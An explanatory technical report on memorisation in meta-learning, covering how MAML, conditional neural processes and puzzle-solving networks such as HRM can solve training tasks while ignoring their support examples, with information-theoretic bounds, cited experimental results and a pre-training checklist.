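# Shortcut solutions that bypass adaptation: when a model solves its training tasks without using the task data

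## Tasks, task data and learners that adapt

Meta-learning is a branch of machine learning in which a model trains on many related prediction problems so that it can later solve a new one from a few examples. Language models do something similar when a user puts a few solved examples before a question. In both cases, the designer wants the examples to affect the answer.

Models meant to adapt to each task from its examples sometimes ignore those examples. If each question reveals which task it belongs to, a large enough network can store one fixed function that answers the questions in every training task, and the examples then have no effect on its output. The network scores very well in training but fails on a new task, because the stored function covers only the training tasks.

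### From one function to many

In ordinary supervised learning, the goal is to find a single function. An engineer collects pairs (x, y), such as photographs and the names of the animals in them, and fits a network g until g(x) is close to y. After that, the network computes its answers from x and its weights alone. According to *Conditional Neural Processes* (Garnelo, Rosenbaum and colleagues, 2018), the usual practice for a new problem is to start again from random weights and repeat the long fitting phase. Little carries over from the old problem, so each new one needs a lot of data.

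Meta-learning moves this up one level. In the method of Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, whole tasks play the part that single data points play in ordinary training. A task here is one prediction problem among many, for instance telling the pose of one particular object. Each task comes with a small set of solved examples, its task data or support set, D = {(x₁, y₁), …, (x_K, y_K)}. The model then has to answer a query x*, an input from the same task whose correct answer y* it does not get to see. Its own answer is ŷ*. Finn, in *The Peculiar Optimization and Regularization Challenges in Multi-Task Learning and Meta-Learning*, a set of lecture slides, treats the entire learner as one function:

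ŷ* = f(D, x*; θ)

Here θ stands for the weights that the tasks share. Take D out and what remains is ordinary supervised learning.

Each round of training samples a task, called a training task, supplies D, compares ŷ* with y* on some queries and adjusts θ to reduce the error. After training, the experimenter measures performance on new tasks, which were not used in training. A learner can generalise to new queries from a training task without generalising to new tasks, or the reverse.

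Most experiments in the field use N-way K-shot classification. Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues (2016), in *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning*, used it with Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, with each character drawn by 20 people. In a 5-way 1-shot task, the model sees one labelled drawing of each of five characters and must sort further drawings into those five classes. In general, D holds K examples of each of N classes, N × K pairs in all, and random guessing is right one time in N. Vinyals and colleagues trained their model on 1,200 of the characters and tested it on the rest. It reached 98.1% accuracy on 5-way 1-shot tasks, where chance is 20%, and 93.8% on 20-way 1-shot tasks, where chance is 5%.

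They also made every training step resemble the eventual test, on the principle that "test and train conditions must match". Each step, which they call an episode, draws a few classes, then a support set and a batch of queries from those classes. Following this sensible principle does not guarantee that the model will need the support set during training.

### Three ways to use the task data

In this report, *adaptation* means any change in the model's answers that the task data causes. The learners most relevant to this subject adapt by quite different mechanisms.

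Model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), the method of Finn and colleagues, adapts by changing the weights. Training looks for starting weights θ from which a few steps of gradient descent on D are enough. One step reads

θ′ = θ − α ∇L_D(θ)

where L_D is the model's error on the task data, ∇L_D(θ) is the direction in which that error grows fastest, and α is the step size. A model with a single weight shows the arithmetic. Let ŷ = θx, and let the task's true rule be y = 3x. The task data is the one pair (1, 3), the error is the squared difference, and the starting weight is θ = 1. The gradient is 2(θ − 3) = −4, so with α = 0.25 the new weight is θ′ = 1 + 1 = 2. For the query x* = 2 the answer moves from 2 to 4. The correct answer is 6, so the step has gone the right way, but not all the way.

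That was the inner step. In the outer step, MAML measures the error of the *updated* weights on the queries and then corrects the *starting* weights:

θ ← θ − β ∇_θ Σᵢ L(θ′ᵢ)

The sum runs over a batch of tasks, L(θ′ᵢ) is the query error after adaptation to task i, and β is a second step size. Because θ′ᵢ depends on θ, the computation takes a gradient through a gradient, which requires an extra backward pass through the network. For example, suppose half the training tasks follow y = 3x and half follow y = −3x, with task data (1, 3) and (1, −3). The best starting weight is then θ = 0, which solves neither task, but one step on the task data moves it halfway to the correct weight, 3 or −3.

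The conditional neural process (CNP) of Garnelo and colleagues keeps its weights fixed and compresses the task data into a vector. One network h turns each pair into a vector, rᵢ = h(xᵢ, yᵢ). The model averages these into a single vector r, so the order of the examples makes no difference. A second network g takes the query and r and returns a prediction, which for a numerical answer consists of a mean and a variance. *On the Conditioning Consistency Gap in Conditional Neural Processes* (2026) still defines a CNP by these parts, under the names encoder, aggregator and decoder.

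In one experiment by Garnelo and colleagues, a CNP adapts to images of handwritten digits. Each task is a single image, a query is the position of a pixel, and the answer is that pixel's brightness. When the task data is one black pixel at the edge, which could belong to almost any digit, the CNP predicts roughly the average of all the digits. As it receives more pixels, its prediction turns into the digit they came from.

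The remaining mechanism is in-context learning, where the examples are part of the model's input. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) studied it in a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. Each prompt lists x₁, f(x₁), x₂, f(x₂) and so on, and ends with a query whose value is missing. For each training prompt, they drew a new random linear function f(x) = w·x, where w contains 20 numbers, and trained the network to predict every value in the list from the pairs before it. They then tested it on new functions without changing its weights. The normalised squared error was 0.02 after 20 examples, the minimum needed to determine w, and 0.0006 after 40.

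Garg and colleagues checked whether such a network could be recalling a similar function from training. The network was trained on about 32 million random versions of w, and using the best match among them to answer would still leave an error of around 0.2. So the network must compute its answer from the examples in the prompt.

Their set-up more or less forced that outcome, though, because they drew the queries independently of w, so only the examples could indicate which function a query belonged to. When the query also carries that information, each mechanism can solve the training tasks without using the task data. In MAML, the starting weights may already solve every training task, leaving the gradient steps almost nothing to correct. In a CNP, the network g may compute its answer from x* and ignore r. A transformer may likewise ignore the examples in its prompt. The training loss measures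 only how close ŷ* is to y*, so it does not penalise an answer reached without D.

### A network that knows its objects by heart

The standard illustration comes from *Meta-Learning without Memorization* (Yin, Tucker and colleagues, 2019). They rendered 100 grey-scale pictures of each of 65 three-dimensional objects, such as aeroplanes, sofas and television monitors, lying on a table at random angles. Each object is a task. The model has to predict the object's angle of rotation, rescaled to run from 0 to 10, from a picture. Fifty objects served for training and 15 as new tasks. Each time a task came up, the model received 15 pictures with their angles as task data and had to predict the angles for 15 more.

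Each object has a fixed reference pose, and the label is the object's rotation from that pose. A picture of an unfamiliar sofa doesn't show what its reference pose is, so a model can't determine the angle from the picture alone, however accurately it processes the image. The task data makes this possible, because a picture labelled with its angle is enough to work out the reference pose. A model that adapts would infer the reference pose from D and measure the query's rotation from it.

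With only fifty training objects, the network has an easier way to solve the tasks, one that uses no task data. It can recognise the object in the query picture, retrieve that object's reference pose from its weights, and work out the angle. This is a *memorisation solution*, a single function of the query alone that solves all the training tasks. It fails on an unseen object because the weights store no reference pose for that object and the network has not learned to get one from D.

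This differs from ordinary overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. The pose network can do well on new pictures of the fifty training objects, so an engineer who tests it on held-out pictures of those objects will see good results and may conclude that nothing is wrong. Yin (2020), in *Meta-Learning without Memorization*, a blog post with the same title as the paper, compares the network to a student who has memorised every type of problem on the syllabus. The student can skip class and still get the homework right, until it includes a type of problem that wasn't on the syllabus.

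Finn describes the pose tasks as having several solutions. At one extreme, the weights store all the reference poses and the model doesn't use D. At the other, the weights store none of them and the model gets each one from D. Other solutions mix the two. Finn also points out that whether memorising the poses does any harm depends on how the model will be used. A factory robot that will only ever handle the same fifty parts loses nothing by memorising them, but memorising becomes a problem if the robot is expected to adapt to a new part.

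Yin and colleagues add an imagined medical case, in which a system suggests prescriptions to doctors. Each patient is a task, the query is the patient's current symptoms, and the task data is the record of how that patient responded to earlier prescriptions. In training, the system could memorise who the patients are and what suits each of them, and ignore their histories. Its suggestions for those patients might be highly accurate. For a new patient, it would rely on what the symptoms suggest for people in general, and so do no better than an ordinary supervised model fitted to everyone's data at once. This failure is harder to spot because symptoms alone are a fairly good guide to the right drug, and the suggestions would lack only the adjustment to the individual that the histories were meant to provide.

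### Measuring what the task data adds

The pose and prescription examples differ in how much the task data adds once the query is known. Information theory puts a number on this. Its basic quantity is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. *Towards a Unification of Logic and Information Theory* (2023) gives the standard definition, which for a quantity Y with possible values y comes to

H(Y) = Σ p(y) log₂(1/p(y))

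A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, because a guess of heads is usually right. A coin with two heads has 0 bits. *Conditional entropy*, H(Y|X), is the average uncertainty that remains in Y once X is known. *Mutual information*, I(Y;X) = H(Y) − H(Y|X), is how much knowing X reduces the uncertainty in Y, on average.

A simple coin game connects these quantities to tasks. The query X is the face shown by a fair coin toss. In one task the correct answer Y is that face, and in the other it is the opposite face. A second, hidden toss decides which task applies. The task data D is one solved example, such as "heads, answer tails", which shows which task it is.

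A player who sees only the face has no idea which answer is right, so H(Y|X) = 1 bit. A player who also sees D is certain, so H(Y|X,D) = 0. The difference is the *conditional mutual information*:

I(Y;D|X) = H(Y|X) − H(Y|X,D) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit

Conditioning on X matters because someone who knows the rule but has not seen the coin still has to guess. D therefore provides no information about the answer on its own, but it provides one full bit to a player who also has the query.

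Now suppose each coin is either gold or silver, and the metal is visible as part of the query. Gold coins always follow the same-face rule and silver coins always follow the opposite-face rule. The query now determines the answer, so H(Y|X) and I(Y;D|X) both drop to 0. The solved example in D is still accurate but adds no information. A player who learns "gold same, silver opposite" will win every round without looking at D. The pose network is the same case with fifty objects instead of two. If a copper coin then appears, its metal doesn't indicate the rule, so D again provides a full bit of information about the answer, but the player has never had a reason to consult it.

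The prescription case is intermediate. Suppose the metal indicates the right rule only nine times in ten. Then H(Y|X) is about 0.47 bits, and since D still removes all the remaining uncertainty about Y, I(Y;D|X) is also about 0.47 bits. A player who ignores D wins 90% of the rounds, which may be mistaken for competence if nobody realizes that 100% was possible.

The same measure applies to the correct answer y* and to the model's answer ŷ*, and the two values can differ. The value for y* describes how much D could contribute to a correct answer, which depends on the tasks, while the value for ŷ* describes how much D actually affects the model's answer. For the copper coin, the first value is 1 bit, but the second is zero if the player answers based on the metal alone.

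## Checking whether the training tasks can be solved without the task data

Before training the model, an engineer can estimate how much the task data D could contribute to a correct answer. The estimate has to cover both the training tasks and the new tasks the model will face later. The danger is that D adds almost nothing on the training tasks but a lot on the new ones.

### Tasks that contradict each other

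Rajendran, Irpan and Jang (2020), in *Meta-Learning Requires Meta-Augmentation*, call a set of tasks *mutually exclusive* if no single model can solve them all at once. In their example, one task labels pictures of dogs 0 and pictures of cats 1, and a second task swaps the labels. Any function of the picture alone gives each picture the same label in both tasks, so it must be wrong in one of them.

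The calculation is the same as in the coin game. If training switches between these two tasks at random with equal probability, then H(Y|X) = 1 bit, the maximum for two possible answers, and one labelled dog in D provides all of that information. If dogs are always labelled 0 and cats always 1, then H(Y|X) = 0 and D adds no information about the label.

Measuring H(Y|X) in bits is more useful than asking whether the tasks are mutually exclusive, because mutual exclusivity is all-or-nothing. If the labels swap in only one task out of ten, the tasks are still mutually exclusive because no single function solves them all, but H(Y|X) is only about 0.47 bits, as with the coins whose metal indicated the right rule nine times in ten. Tasks that contradict each other on one picture in a thousand are also mutually exclusive, but training on them puts almost no pressure on the model to use D.

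Variety alone doesn't make tasks contradict each other. Two tasks can contradict each other only on a query they share, and the pose tasks share none, since a picture of a sofa never appears in an aeroplane's task. Adding a thousand more objects would still not make the tasks mutually exclusive.

Rajendran and colleagues note that a standard dataset has exactly one label for each example, so H(Y|X) is zero bits. Few-shot classification usually avoids this because its designers renumber the classes for each task. Yin and colleagues observe that meta-learning methods had relied on this kind of careful task design without stating it as a requirement.

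### When ignoring the task data does harm

Yin and colleagues define *complete memorisation* as the case where

I(ŷ*;D|x*,θ) = 0

Given the query and the weights θ, D carries no information about the model's answer, so replacing D with another task's examples would not change the prediction. The condition includes θ because training may store a great deal of information about the training tasks in the weights. The definition concerns only the examples that the model receives with the query.

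Nothing in this definition refers to accuracy, and a model can satisfy it and still be right every time. So Yin and colleagues add a condition for when complete memorisation becomes a problem on new tasks:

I(y*;D|x*) ≫ I(ŷ*;D|x*,θ)

The left side concerns the correct answer, and the right side concerns the model's answer. When D adds nothing on new tasks, the left side is also zero, and a model loses nothing by ignoring D.

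Suppose a model classifies handwritten digits, where each task is one person's handwriting and D is a few of that person's digits with their labels. If every future writer forms clear digits, the image alone determines the label, and the designer could have trained an ordinary classifier. But if some writers' 1 looks just like other people's 7, D can provide up to one bit of information about the label of those digits, and a network that ignores it will make avoidable mistakes. Because a change of writers can make D useful even when the network stays the same, the engineer has to check whether D adds information on the tasks the model will meet in use.

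Yin and colleagues don't attach a number to the "≫" in this condition, so someone has to judge how many avoidable errors are acceptable. A large right side doesn't guarantee good answers, because D may be making the model's answer worse. That happens in learner overfitting, where the model uses D successfully on training tasks but in a way that doesn't carry over to new ones. Rajendran and colleagues point out that learner overfitting can occur with mutually exclusive tasks too, so a model trained on tasks that pass this check can still fail on new ones.

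### Two limits on what the task data can add

I(y*;D|x*) is hard to calculate directly because D can be any of a huge number of support sets, but two simpler quantities give upper bounds on it.

One is the uncertainty about the answer. By definition,

I(y*;D|x*) = H(y*|x*) − H(y*|x*,D) ≤ H(y*|x*)

The inequality holds because entropy can't be negative. D cannot remove more uncertainty than there was to begin with. (For a numerical answer such as an angle, this requires rounding to a fixed precision first, so that there is a finite list of possible answers.)

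The other ceiling is the uncertainty about the task. Let T be the identity of the task. If the examples and the query are separate draws from the same task, the only use of D is to help work out T. Someone who already knows T and the query learns nothing more about y* from D, so I(y*;D|x*,T) = 0. It follows that

I(y*;D|x*) ≤ I(y*;D,T|x*)
= I(y*;T|x*) + I(y*;D|x*,T)
= I(y*;T|x*)
≤ H(T|x*)

The first line holds because D and T together provide at least as much information as D alone. The second line splits that combined information into what T provides and what D adds once T is known, which is zero. The last step holds because T cannot provide more information than there is uncertainty about T.

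Checking both ceilings is useful because either can be near zero while the other is high. Suppose the query includes a patient's name, and a drug works for that patient on half of all occasions, by chance. The uncertainty about the answer is then 1 bit. But the name identifies the task, so H(T|x*) = 0, and the patient's history can't improve the prediction of a model that already knows this patient.

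The opposite case is Yin and colleagues' version of Omniglot, where each handwritten character keeps the same label, from 1 to 20, in every task. The 1,200 training characters are divided evenly among the labels, 60 to each, and each task uses one character per label. A query contains only one of the task's 20 characters, which leaves 19 × log₂ 60, or about 112 bits, of uncertainty about the task. But the query alone determines its label, because each character's label never changes, so H(y*|x*) = 0.

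### Fifty known objects and one unknown

Both ceilings depend on which collection of tasks the engineer is considering, as the pose example shows. If we round the angle to one of 32 equal sectors, complete uncertainty about it is log₂ 32 = 5 bits.

Before seeing a training query, one has log₂ 50, or about 5.6 bits, of uncertainty about which of the fifty objects it will show. If the objects are easy to tell apart, the picture removes all of this uncertainty, and the model can work out the angle by comparing the picture with the memorised reference pose. Both ceilings are then zero, so D can't add anything.

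Suppose all 32 reference poses are equally likely for an unseen object. Even a perfectly clear picture then leaves 5 bits of uncertainty about the angle, which one labelled picture in D removes completely.

| Quantity, in bits | The 50 training objects | An unseen object |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the task, H(T\|x*) | 0 | 5 or more |
| Uncertainty about the answer, H(y*\|x*) | 0 | 5 |
| Uncertainty left after D, H(y*\|x*,D) | 0 | 0 |
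| What D can add, I(y*;D\|x*) | 0 | 5 |

The 5-bit figure depends on the assumption about reference poses. If nearly all sofas had the same reference pose, a model could guess a new sofa's pose from earlier sofas, and D would provide fewer than 5 bits.

In the right-hand column, H(y*|x*) for a new task has to include every reference pose the object might have had, as far as anyone could tell beforehand. The 15 test objects also have one reference pose each, so computing H(y*|x*) from their pooled pictures and angles would give zero again. But that calculation uses the test labels, so it doesn't show that new tasks can be solved without D.

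To check whether the training tasks can be solved without the task data D, an engineer can train an ordinary supervised network to predict y* from x* alone, then measure its *log loss* on held-out queries from the same tasks. The log loss is the average of log₂(1/q), where q is the probability the network assigned to the correct answer. Its expected value is at least H(y*|x*), so a loss of 0.05 bits shows that D can add at most about 0.05 bits of information about y*. Similarly, the held-out log loss of a classifier trained to predict the training task T from x* gives an upper bound on H(T|x*). The queries must be held out because a large network can memorize individual images, even with random labels. A high loss is only weak evidence that the tasks require D, since the network may be too weak to find the pattern.

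### How the query identifies the task

The most obvious leak is an input that identifies the task. Yin and colleagues demonstrated this with sine waves. Each training task used one of 20 amplitudes, and the model had to predict the wave's height at a given point. The point alone didn't reveal the amplitude, so both MAML and the CNP learned to infer it from the examples. When the researchers added a one-hot input marking the amplitude, both methods memorised the training tasks completely and did badly on new waves. In real data, such an input could be a customer number, a file name or a machine's serial number.

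A model can also identify a task without a code by recognising the object in the input, as in the pose tasks. Patients can be just as easy to recognise, as can speakers in a personalised speech recogniser.

The range of the inputs can also identify the task. Rajendran and colleagues divided the line from −5 to 5 into ten short intervals with gaps between them and gave each interval a sine wave with its own amplitude and phase. An input of 4.2 can only come from the last interval, so it identifies its task without a label. Because of the gaps, one continuous curve can pass through all ten pieces, and a network can learn that curve instead of learning how to fit a wave to examples. A similar problem could occur with factory data if each machine runs at its own temperature and temperature is an input.

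When each class keeps the same label in every task, a model can learn which label goes with which class and ignore the task data. The inputs may show no sign of this, since the tasks otherwise look like ordinary few-shot classification.

In reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error, the leak may be a stated goal. Finn gives the example of a robot that trains on tasks such as "close drawer", "hammer" and "stack", and is then asked to "close box". The task data is the robot's own trials in the new task. If the robot receives the goal along with each situation, it can learn a behaviour for each training goal and ignore the trials. This does no harm if the robot understands "close box" well enough to close the box without the trials, but it does if the phrase is just an unfamiliar code to the robot. When the instruction is itself the task data, the leak can come from a camera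 image, which may already show which instruction the robot has received.

A leak makes the shortcut possible but not certain. Rajendran and colleagues trained MAML on Omniglot in fixed groups of five characters with fixed labels. When they stopped training early enough, it still reached 98.1% accuracy on new characters, compared with 98.7% with the usual reshuffling. Yin and colleagues also used fixed labels, but with 20 classes and one example of each, and MAML reached only 7.8%, where chance is 5%. These results show that a count of zero bits can't predict how a particular training run will end. The two experiments differ in several respects, so they don't show which difference decided the outcome.

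### Puzzle codes in the Hierarchical Reasoning Model

One well-known recent system uses a task code by design. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025), by Guan Wang and colleagues, presents HRM, a small network that solves puzzles from the ARC-AGI benchmark. The task data for each puzzle are pairs of coloured grids, usually two or three, which show how an unstated rule turns an input grid into an output grid. The query is a new input grid, to which the solver must apply the rule. HRM has 27 million weights and solved 41% of the puzzles in the benchmark's first public evaluation set.

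HRM never receives the pairs as context for the query. Its only inputs are a single grid and a puzzle identifier, according to *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025), an analysis by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark. The identifier names the puzzle and any rotation or recolouring applied to it, and the network looks up a learned vector for it. This works only for identifiers present in training.

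*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* describes training HRM on the example pairs of the evaluation puzzles, together with a large stock of other puzzles. The answers to the test grids were not in the training data. The task data therefore affects HRM's answers through gradient steps during training, and ARC Prize classes the method as a form of test-time training, in which a network trains on the examples of the puzzles it is about to answer. When ARC Prize ran HRM on 100 hidden puzzles, the model trained and answered in a single run and scored 32%.

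HRM meets the formal definition of complete memorisation even though its weights have been fitted to D. Once the weights are fixed, D is not an input, so I(ŷ*;D|x*,θ) is zero by construction. Unlike the pose network, HRM uses its task data during training, but it cannot use the examples of a new puzzle once training stops.

To measure how much HRM gains from other puzzles, ARC Prize also retrained it on the 400 evaluation puzzles without the other 560. The score fell only from 41% to 31%, so most of the performance came from fitting the evaluation puzzles and a smaller part came from training on the others.

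Later work on HRM's successors shows how heavily these models depend on each puzzle's code. Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, took one such trained network that solved 40% of the public evaluation puzzles and replaced each identifier with a blank or random one. Accuracy fell to 0% in both cases. This is consistent with the ceilings, since a grid without its code gives very little information about the rule. Zhao, Wheeler and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Sparse Memory for Recurrent Reasoning*, found that the table of codes can hold more than 30 times as many learned numbers as the network itself, about 448 million for the first version of the benchmark. Their own system can adapt to an unseen puzzle by fitting a new code of 512 numbers while the shared weights stay fixed. This lets it use new examples after training, but each puzzle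 requires further optimisation.

In defence of the design, HRM's developers told ARC Prize that giving the network the examples as context had worked well on larger collections of similar puzzles, but that codes did much better on the small ARC set. ARC Prize didn't repeat those experiments. Researchers still use the protocol. For example, *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a network that reaches 59.5% on the first version of the benchmark with two attempts per puzzle.

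A designer who wants a model to learn a new rule from examples in its input would run a risk by supplying both the examples and the code. The code reduces H(T|x*) to zero, so the examples would add nothing in training, and a good score on puzzles with trained codes wouldn't show whether the network could learn a rule from the examples.

### A checklist before training

1. Write down exactly what counts as D. Everything else that the model receives belongs to the query, including identifiers, sensor settings and goal descriptions.
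2. Look for queries that have different answers in different training tasks, and estimate how often they occur. If there are none, a memorisation solution exists.
3. Train one network to predict the answer from the query alone and another to name the task from it. Test both on held-out queries from the training tasks. A very low loss on either means that D has almost nothing to add in training.
4. For new tasks, ask how uncertain the answer would be to someone who knew every training task and saw the query but not D.
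5. If D adds almost nothing in training or in use, consider an ordinary supervised model. If it adds almost nothing in training but a lot in use, change the tasks or the training method before relying on the model to adapt.

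## Why training settles on the shortcut and why it fails on new tasks

If a model can identify each training task from the queries alone, it can solve the tasks by memorising them. There is usually also a solution that adapts to each task's examples, and both can bring the training loss close to zero. Training often ends at the memorisation solution. How badly the model then does on new tasks depends on the kind of learner. A conditional neural process that has memorised its training tasks gets almost nothing from a new task's examples. MAML can still get something from them, because it takes gradient steps on them even if it didn't need those steps in training.

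### No error, no gradient

MAML changes its weights in response to errors on the task data. If the starting weights make no errors there, the inner step has nothing to correct. The one-weight model used earlier to introduce MAML shows this once its inputs carry a code. Half the training tasks follow y = 3x and half follow y = −3x. Let the code c be +1 in the first kind of task and −1 in the second, and give the model a second weight, ω, to go with it:

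ŷ = θx + ωcx

With θ = 0 and ω = 3, the model answers 3x or −3x, whichever is right. The task data (1, 3) comes with c = +1, so the prediction is 3 and the error is zero. The gradient of the squared error is therefore also zero, and the inner step leaves both weights unchanged. The error on the queries is zero with these weights too, so the outer step doesn't change them either. Training has reached a *stationary point*, a setting of the weights that gradient descent doesn't leave.

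Without the code, any starting weight is wrong for at least half the tasks, so the outer loss can become small only if the inner step corrects the weight for those tasks.

Yin and colleagues describe the same effect in deep networks. If some θ comes close to solving every training task, MAML may converge to a point where the adapted weights barely differ from θ. A real network's error is never exactly zero, so some gradient remains, but it may be very small. In their Omniglot experiment with fixed labels, the starting weights already classified 99.2% of the training queries correctly, so the gradient steps could improve accuracy by less than one percentage point.

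On a new task the starting weights do make errors, so the gradient is no longer zero. Suppose the toy model is given the task y = 5x, with c = +1 and task data (1, 5). Its prediction is 3, the gradient for each weight is 2(3 − 5) = −4, and a step of size 0.25 gives θ = 1 and ω = 4. The model now predicts 5x, which is correct.

A deep network that has learned the shortcut is unlikely to adapt well to a new task. It has far more weights than the task has examples, so many different changes to the weights would reduce the error on those examples, and some of these changes would not improve its answer to the next query. Normally the outer step addresses this by selecting starting weights from which a few steps on D also improve the answers to the queries. If the starting weights already solve the training tasks without D, this selection mostly stops. Yin and colleagues therefore attribute MAML's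 failures on new tasks to the poor starting weights, since the method can in principle still learn from the examples.

### A summary that the network doesn't read

A CNP has no gradient steps to fall back on, so it can use a new task's examples only if training has taught the network g to read the summary r. A simplified version of g shows why this may not happen. Let r be a single number and let

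ŷ* = m(x*) + b·r

where m(x*) is the part of the answer that comes from the query alone and b is the weight on the summary. If e is the error ŷ* − y*, the gradient of e² with respect to b is 2er. As m gets better at answering the training queries, e shrinks, and so does any pressure on b to grow. In fact b may come under pressure to shrink. Two support sets from the same task generally give slightly different summaries, while the right answer to a given query stays the same, so a nonzero b adds noise to an answer that m already gets right.

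The network h, which produces the summary, also gets almost no training when e or b is near zero, because its gradient passes through b and contains the factor 2eb. As a result, the summary isn't useful, the predictor doesn't use it, and neither part provides much gradient for improving the other.

Yin and colleagues note that either of two failures is enough for complete memorisation: the summary does not depend on the task data, or the answer does not depend on the summary. Pan, Rajak and Shrivastava (2021), in *Meta-Regularization by Enforcing Mutual-Exclusiveness*, saw signs of the first failure in a memory-augmented neural network, a learner that reads the labelled examples one after another and compresses them into a summary. When they trained it on Omniglot with fixed labels, the summaries of different tasks became very close to one another as memorisation set in, so the summaries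 contained less and less information about which task was present. They describe a similar collapse in MAML, where the adapted weights for different tasks end up close to one another and to the starting weights.

### Scores on new tasks

Yin and colleagues tested ordinary MAML and CNP models on task sets that permit memorisation. The sine-wave experiment is the cleanest because they controlled exactly what identified the task, which was a code for the wave's amplitude. For the test, they drew amplitudes from the whole range between 0.1 and 4 and gave each wave a random code, so only the examples indicated the true amplitude.

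The table shows mean squared error for the waves and poses (lower is better) and accuracy for the classification tasks (higher is better). The last column shows what a model could score without using the task data or learning anything about individual tasks. For the waves and poses, the scores in that column are calculated from the published set-ups and are not results from the paper.

| New tasks | MAML | CNP | Simple guess |
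|---|---|---|---|
| Sine waves, smaller support set | 0.46 | 0.91 | about 0.7 (always the average wave) |
| Sine waves, larger support set | 0.13 | 0.92 | about 0.7 (always the average wave) |
| Object pose | 5.39 | 8.48 | about 8.3 (always the average pose) |
| Omniglot, 20-way 1-shot, fixed labels | 7.8% | not tested | 5% (chance) |
| MiniImagenet, 5-way 1-shot, fixed labels | 26.3% | not tested | 20% (chance) |

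On the sine waves, more examples cut MAML's error from 0.46 to 0.13 but left the CNP's unchanged, as expected if MAML's gradient steps still respond to the examples and the CNP's predictor does not. The CNP also did worse than a model that always predicts a wave of average amplitude, because its curves followed the code, which was now random.

If the pose labels are spread evenly from 0 to 10, a model that always answers 5, the mean, has an expected squared error of (10 − 0)²/12, or about 8.33. The CNP's error was 8.48, so it would have done about as well by ignoring both the query and the 15 labelled pictures it had of each new object. Yin and colleagues also trained one ordinary network on all the objects together and then fine-tuned it on the pictures of each new object. This simpler method had an error of 7.33, lower than that of the CNP, which is designed to learn from a few examples.

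MAML's 5.39 is better than either, but it still means a typical miss of about 2.3 units on a ten-unit scale. However, Rajendran and colleagues found that the published code used too much *weight decay*, a penalty on large weights, and that removing it cut MAML's error to 3.74. *Rethinking Meta-Learning from a Learning Lens* (Wang, Qiang and colleagues, 2024) reports 3.11 for plain MAML with 10 examples per object and 2.50 with 15, using the same numbers of training and test objects. So a good part of the original 5.39 probably came from tuning. These later figures make the pose result weaker evidence about MAML than it first appears, but they don't show that memorisation is harmless, since test error alone can't show which solution a run has reached.

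The classification results are harder to attribute to tuning. Yin and colleagues trained on 64 of the 100 classes of photographs in MiniImagenet and gave each training class a permanent label from 1 to 5. On new classes, MAML classified 26.3% of images correctly, compared with 20% for guessing. A nearest-neighbour rule, which gives each query the label of the most similar example, gets 41.1%, a figure that Yin and colleagues took from earlier work. With five examples per class, MAML's accuracy rose to 41.6%, still below the nearest-neighbour rule's 51.0%.

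On Omniglot, five examples per class raised MAML's average from 7.8% to 50.7%, but with a spread of 22.9 percentage points across runs. With a spread that wide, the average may combine runs that went well with runs that failed.

### Identical settings, different failures

Yin and colleagues found that training on the pose data had two distinct outcomes. Some runs memorised the objects completely, and others learned to use the task data. The outcome depended partly on the random initial weights and the random choice of data for each gradient step.

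The runs that memorised had lower training error, so an engineer who trains several models and keeps the one with the lowest training loss would tend to keep one that memorised.

The memorising model probably reaches a lower error because its poses are refined throughout training, while an adapting model has to work out each reference pose afresh from a few pictures and never gets it exactly right. Gogoi, Tiwari and Verma (2024), in *Perturbing the Gradient for Alleviating Meta Overfitting*, describe the memorisation solution as the deepest valley in the training-loss landscape. They argue this rather than measure it, but the pose runs fit their account, since the runs that adapted had settled at a higher training loss and were still the better models.

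Rajendran and colleagues found that such training can go wrong even without memorisation. They trained MAML on MiniImagenet with the classes in fixed groups of five and the labels in a fixed order. Accuracy on new classes averaged 30.2%, and every run overfitted. They examined two runs that differed only in the random seed, which sets the random choices in training. In one, the model did well on the training tasks even before it took a gradient step, so it had memorised them. In the other, the model did well only after the gradient steps, so it was using the task data, but it still did poorly on new classes.

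The second run is a case of learner overfitting, in which a model learns to use examples from its training tasks but can't use new ones. One possible explanation is task identification. Sixty-four classes in fixed groups of five make only about a dozen tasks, so a model could use the labelled pictures to identify which task it has been given, then recall the labels for that group. The task data would change the model's answers, but the model would have no labels to recall for an unfamiliar group of classes. Rajendran and colleagues didn't establish which procedure their model had learned.

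Better evidence that the two failures are separate comes from learners that can't ignore the task data. Matching networks and the similar prototypical networks label a query by comparing it with the labelled examples. Rajendran and colleagues found that training on fixed groups of classes, rather than constantly changing ones, lowered accuracy on new classes from 39.8% to 33.8% for matching networks and from 37.2% to 32.5% for prototypical networks. Memorised labels can't explain these drops, because neither network can store a permanent label for a class. The networks may instead have learned a method of comparison that suits only the training groups.

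This report uses "learner overfitting" in the same sense as Rajendran and colleagues, where the model answers new queries from its training tasks correctly. Gogoi and colleagues use the term for a model that fits a task's few labelled examples and then fails on other queries from the same task, which is closer to ordinary overfitting.

| Failure | New queries from training tasks | Use of D on training tasks | New tasks |
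|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary overfitting to data points | Poor | May or may not use it | Usually poor |
| Memorisation | Good | Ignores it | Poor if D is needed |
| Learner overfitting | Good | Uses it | Poor |

The distinction affects which remedy an engineer should choose. More pictures of the same fifty objects are a sensible remedy for ordinary overfitting, because they make it harder for a network to rely on remembering individual pictures. They don't stop it from memorising fifty reference poses, and may help it do so more accurately. The usual penalties on the weights don't help much with this memorisation either, as weight decay reduced the CNP's pose error only from 8.48 to 6.86. More pictures per object won't necessarily help with learner overfitting, because the model lacks experience of different tasks.

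### Which solution is simpler?

Neural networks are often said to favour simple solutions, but researchers disagree about whether memorising is simpler than adapting. Yin and colleagues argue that memorising is more complex, because the weights must contain everything needed to answer queries from every training task. Gogoi and colleagues likewise describe the memorised function as highly complex. Pan and colleagues, however, call a single function for all tasks the simplest way to solve them.

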